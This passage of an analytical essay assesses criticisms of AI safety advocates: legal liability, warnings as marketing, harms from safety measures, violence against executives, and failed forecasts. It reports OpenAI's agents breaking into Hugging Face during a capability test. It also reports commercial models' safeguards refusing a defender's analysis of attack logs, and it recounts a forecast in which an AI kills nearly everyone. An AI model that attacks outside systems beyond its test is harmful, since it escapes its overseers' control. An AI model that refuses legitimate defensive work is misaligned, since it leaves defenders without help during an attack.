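Elmore's account of public anger is more convincing than her account of the law. Warnings from laboratory staff would help an accuser, like the engineer's memo in the blackout example. But the US Constitution forbids laws that punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, so American prosecutors would have to use existing crimes such as manslaughter and show what each person did. After the Titan disaster, investigators said they would have recommended referring OceanGate's chief executive for possible prosecution had he survived, but he had controlled the company. An ordinary engineer at an AI laboratory would be much harder to convict. One reader who replied to Elmore thought laboratory leaders would instead become heroes if they agreed to a pause before a catastrophe.

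The charge would be hardest for Anthropic to answer if one of its models caused serious harm and company records showed that the old pledge would have prevented that model's training. It would be unfair to blame outside campaigners who had opposed the AI labs from the beginning, but a politician could still do so by treating everyone who had ever worried about AI as one movement.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

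In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in the magazine Prospect, the British science writer Philip Ball argues that the public has accepted a myth cultivated by technology companies, of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us. In his view, the myth makes it seem natural that AI should be especially dangerous and that its makers should explain the danger. He complains that journalists repeated the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger without asking why people in the industry should count as the authorities.

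Other critics focus more on money. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* treats the warnings as both a sales tactic and an honest prediction, because executives begged Congress for regulation while trying to sell their products to the government. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She thinks the company has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors.

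Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe, replied to accusations of this kind on 15 October. He distinguishes three motives that critics attribute to the companies: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can meet. The last is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Alexander says all three accusations are clearly false and gives three arguments.

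He begins with experts who don't work for the big companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Some people have also risked or given up money over their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he could have lost $2 million in company shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

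This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as a sales campaign. Alexander claims that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. The evidence doesn't quite show that, because his survey figures don't compare the two groups. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Alexander describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company a few lines after saying that Hinton quit a job at Google. Hinton is better evidence as someone who left a company so he could speak freely.

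Alexander next argues that the company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. On 27 October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, according to a 62-page record of the discussion. In a 2017 interview he worried that a race between companies would make them neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. Gizmodo quotes Sam Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime.

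These records make it very unlikely that Amodei or Altman invented his fears to sell a product. But the records also strengthen the charge that worried people built what they feared. If both men were sincerely worried years before they ran their companies, they went ahead despite those worries.

Finally, Alexander argues that a company would have to be incredibly stupid to promote itself by saying its product might kill everyone. Some evidence from 2026 supports him, since Amodei's September essay made him a target for the president's allies and most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. But the warnings evidently did not deter investors, who paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares two months after that essay. The prospect of a machine that can improve itself may attract investors even if it alarms voters. Companies also sometimes make stupid decisions, so this is the weakest of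 his three arguments.

None of the three fully answers Ball. He thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, so proof of their sincerity would not surprise him. His complaint is about who gets to define the problem. Alexander's survey helps by showing that many academic researchers share the worry, but it covers AI researchers, not people who study labour, law or the effects of technology on society. Ball's objection also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since someone who profits from describing a danger can still be right about it.

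The accusation that companies seek regulation that favours them is easier to test, because critics can read the rules a company asks for. The pre-release tests that Amodei wanted would cover Anthropic's own models, but they could still favour large companies. If testing cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million would spend everything it had. Exempting weaker models would protect most start-ups, but not a small company with a very capable model. The French developer Mistral told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

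The economist Bruce Yandle uses the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" to describe alliances between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they removed competition. Similarly, an AI safety campaigner can be sincere even if a developer backs the same bill for profit. The charge of self-interest would have substance against a developer if internal messages showed that its executives didn't believe their own warnings, or if it won a law that restricted its rivals and exempted its own models. The charge would apply to a campaigner only if she had known about the developer's conduct and helped.

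### Can safety measures cause harm?

A critic could fairly say that a safety measure led to the break-ins of 2026. They happened during tests of how dangerous the models were, the kind of precaution many advocates want. Without OpenAI's test, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI could have run the test without causing an attack, though, by isolating it better and stopping at the first alerts. Without the test, the model's abilities might have been discovered only after release, when criminals could have used them. The episode is a strong reason to treat such tests as dangerous. An advocate who demanded testing but never mentioned containment would deserve some blame, although much less than OpenAI.

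The attack also revealed a different problem with safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that safeguards on commercial models blocked part of the company's response. After its monitoring system detected the intrusion, staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards rejected the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one.

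Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, run on its own computers. The company says it finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, without the stolen passwords and keys in the log leaving its systems. It did not name the companies whose models had refused, or say how much time it lost. OpenAI (2026) does not mention the refusals in its account of the incident, but says it later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' security abilities.

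Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready. A company full of AI engineers can easily follow that advice, but a reader who commented on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations should do if they could not afford the hardware. The same refusal in the middle of an attack could be much more serious for a hospital or a local council.

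An invented example shows why a better filter alone can't easily solve the problem. Suppose a commercial model receives 1,000 requests containing attack code, 900 from defenders and 100 from criminals. The requests look alike, so a filter that blocks 90% of them stops 90 criminal requests and 810 legitimate ones. If the company had already verified the identities behind 800 of the legitimate requests and exempted them, the filter would block only 90 legitimate requests and the same 90 criminal ones. Identity checks therefore help much more than loosening the filter. But if the criminals can switch to an open-weight model with no safeguards, the filter prevents less harm while still blocking defenders' requests.

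The developers chose these filters, so an advocate who had asked only for "safeguards" would bear little blame for how they worked. She would bear more if she had campaigned for a law that made companies refuse all requests containing attack code, after security experts had warned her that it would hurt defenders. If a hospital then lost patients' records because no model would help it, this charge would have substance. The rule and the victim would be known and the causal link between them plausible, as with the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign.

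### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They say he carried a document with the names and addresses of AI executives (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, to which he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

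Messages from the suspect in the Sam Altman attack suggest that fear of AI was part of the motive. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him calling AI development "a race to the grave" and writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He posted some of these messages in an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI.

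Two days after the petrol bomb, two people allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. Police were still investigating when Gizmodo reported that the initial suspects had left jail, so that case is weak evidence about the effect of anyone's language. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that intruders had left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers". The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. Those disputes were about local data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to extinction.

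OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on Altman's home partly on irresponsible talk about AI, and described "doomers" as people with a dark view of humanity. The argument for his view is that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone he loves may think violence is justified. Some advocates have made this worse, as John Sherman did with his remark about burning down the labs. Elmore's comparison with the Nuremberg trials also likens developers to war criminals, although she is predicting lawful punishment through courts and prison sentences.

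Gizmodo turned Lehane's argument against his employer, noting that Altman and other executives had spent years telling the public that AI could end the world. Enthusiasm about AI may have a similar effect. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives.

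People who study extremism find many grievances behind hostility to AI. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found that much anti-AI commentary was about the concentration of wealth, lost jobs, electricity prices and officials who seemed indifferent. The extremism research network GNET (2026) traces violent opposition to technology to several movements, including some anarchists and eco-fascists. These groups, whose ideas did not originate with safety advocates, regard technology as a single "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs, and have recently made AI one of its main symbols.

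Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both campaign groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages in its open chat group over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of banning him, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

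Stop AI said the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when the answer was yes, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which has issued some of the best-known warnings about AI, condemned the attack.

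Stop AI had faced a similar problem the previous November, when it feared that one of its associates might be dangerous and said publicly that it had alerted the security staff of major AI companies. The forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces its statement, along with one from PauseAI US condemning threats of violence. The associate had closer ties to Stop AI than Moreno-Gama had to PauseAI, but the group acted as a responsible organisation should.

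PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people with no lawful way to act may end up acting alone. That is plausible but hard to prove. The suspect had found two peaceful campaign groups and, if the prosecutors are right, still turned to violence.

In September's Quinnipiac survey, 38% of American adults, or about 100 million people, were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. But if alarming messages reached 100 million people and pushed one in 50 million to violence, they would cause two attacks. Advocates may therefore bear some causal responsibility for violence, but an honest warning about a serious danger isn't wrong merely because one listener in 50 million might react violently. Campaigners can lower the risk of violence by criticising companies and policies without calling for revenge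 on individuals.

This charge would have substance against a group if an attacker had worked for it, quoted its leaders' calls to action, and been allowed to stay after others reported his threats. The evidence so far supports the charge against a few reckless remarks much more than against advocacy in general.

### Have advocates cried wolf?

Warnings about AI have been common for years, and no catastrophe has followed. Ball points out that Coxon and Hubinger said little that was new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014. Developers have also raised alarms that look exaggerated in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

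Forecasts with dates are the easiest to check. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. The forecasters thought extremely powerful AI was most likely to arrive in 2027, which Pinker notes was only weeks away when he wrote. He acknowledges that their median dates were later.

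A forecaster's most likely year for such AI to arrive can be earlier than her median year. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that it arrives by the end of 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 12% for 2029, with the remaining 48% for later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The total passes 50% only in 2029, which is her median. If the AI doesn't arrive in 2027, she hasn't clearly made a mistake. But a group that puts 2027 in its title should expect people to remember that year instead of the median.

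Other warnings give only a probability, say what could happen, or depend on a condition. Each needs a different test.

| Warning | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a large group of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | September 2027 | Evidence that agents could not have done it; a quiet year alone would count less |
| Amodei: AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | May 2030 | Unemployment staying far below 10% |
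| Hubinger: the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10% | September 2036 | A decade of survival, but only slightly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone dies | None | Someone building it and people surviving |

To see the arithmetic behind the Hubinger row, suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the risk over the decade is 10% and that it is zero. If humanity survives the decade, her confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If the estimate had been 80%, her confidence in it should fall to about 17% (0.10 ÷ 0.60). So "we're still here" is a good argument against someone who was nearly certain of disaster by now, but a poor one against someone who gave it a modest probability.

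Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is conditional on AI far more capable than people, so releasing a chatbot that killed no one does not refute it. Calls for regulation also get mistaken for forecasts, though people can want precautions without expecting a disaster soon. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause and no catastrophe followed, but the letter had not predicted one by any particular date.

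A better objection from critics is that nothing short of the end of the world seems able to test a warning with no deadline. Advocates can answer by naming smaller signs they expect to see first. The attack on Hugging Face was one such sign. It supports the part of the warning about control but does not show that a more capable system would kill everyone. Advocates would be more convincing if they also said in advance which results would make them less worried.

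Unlike the other four charges, this one would get weaker after an AI disaster and stronger during a period without one. It would do the most damage if a government closed data centres because advocates had predicted a disaster in a particular year, thousands of construction workers lost their jobs, and the year passed without incident. The advocates might say the closures had prevented the disaster, but like the defenders of the Y2K repairs, they would have trouble proving it.
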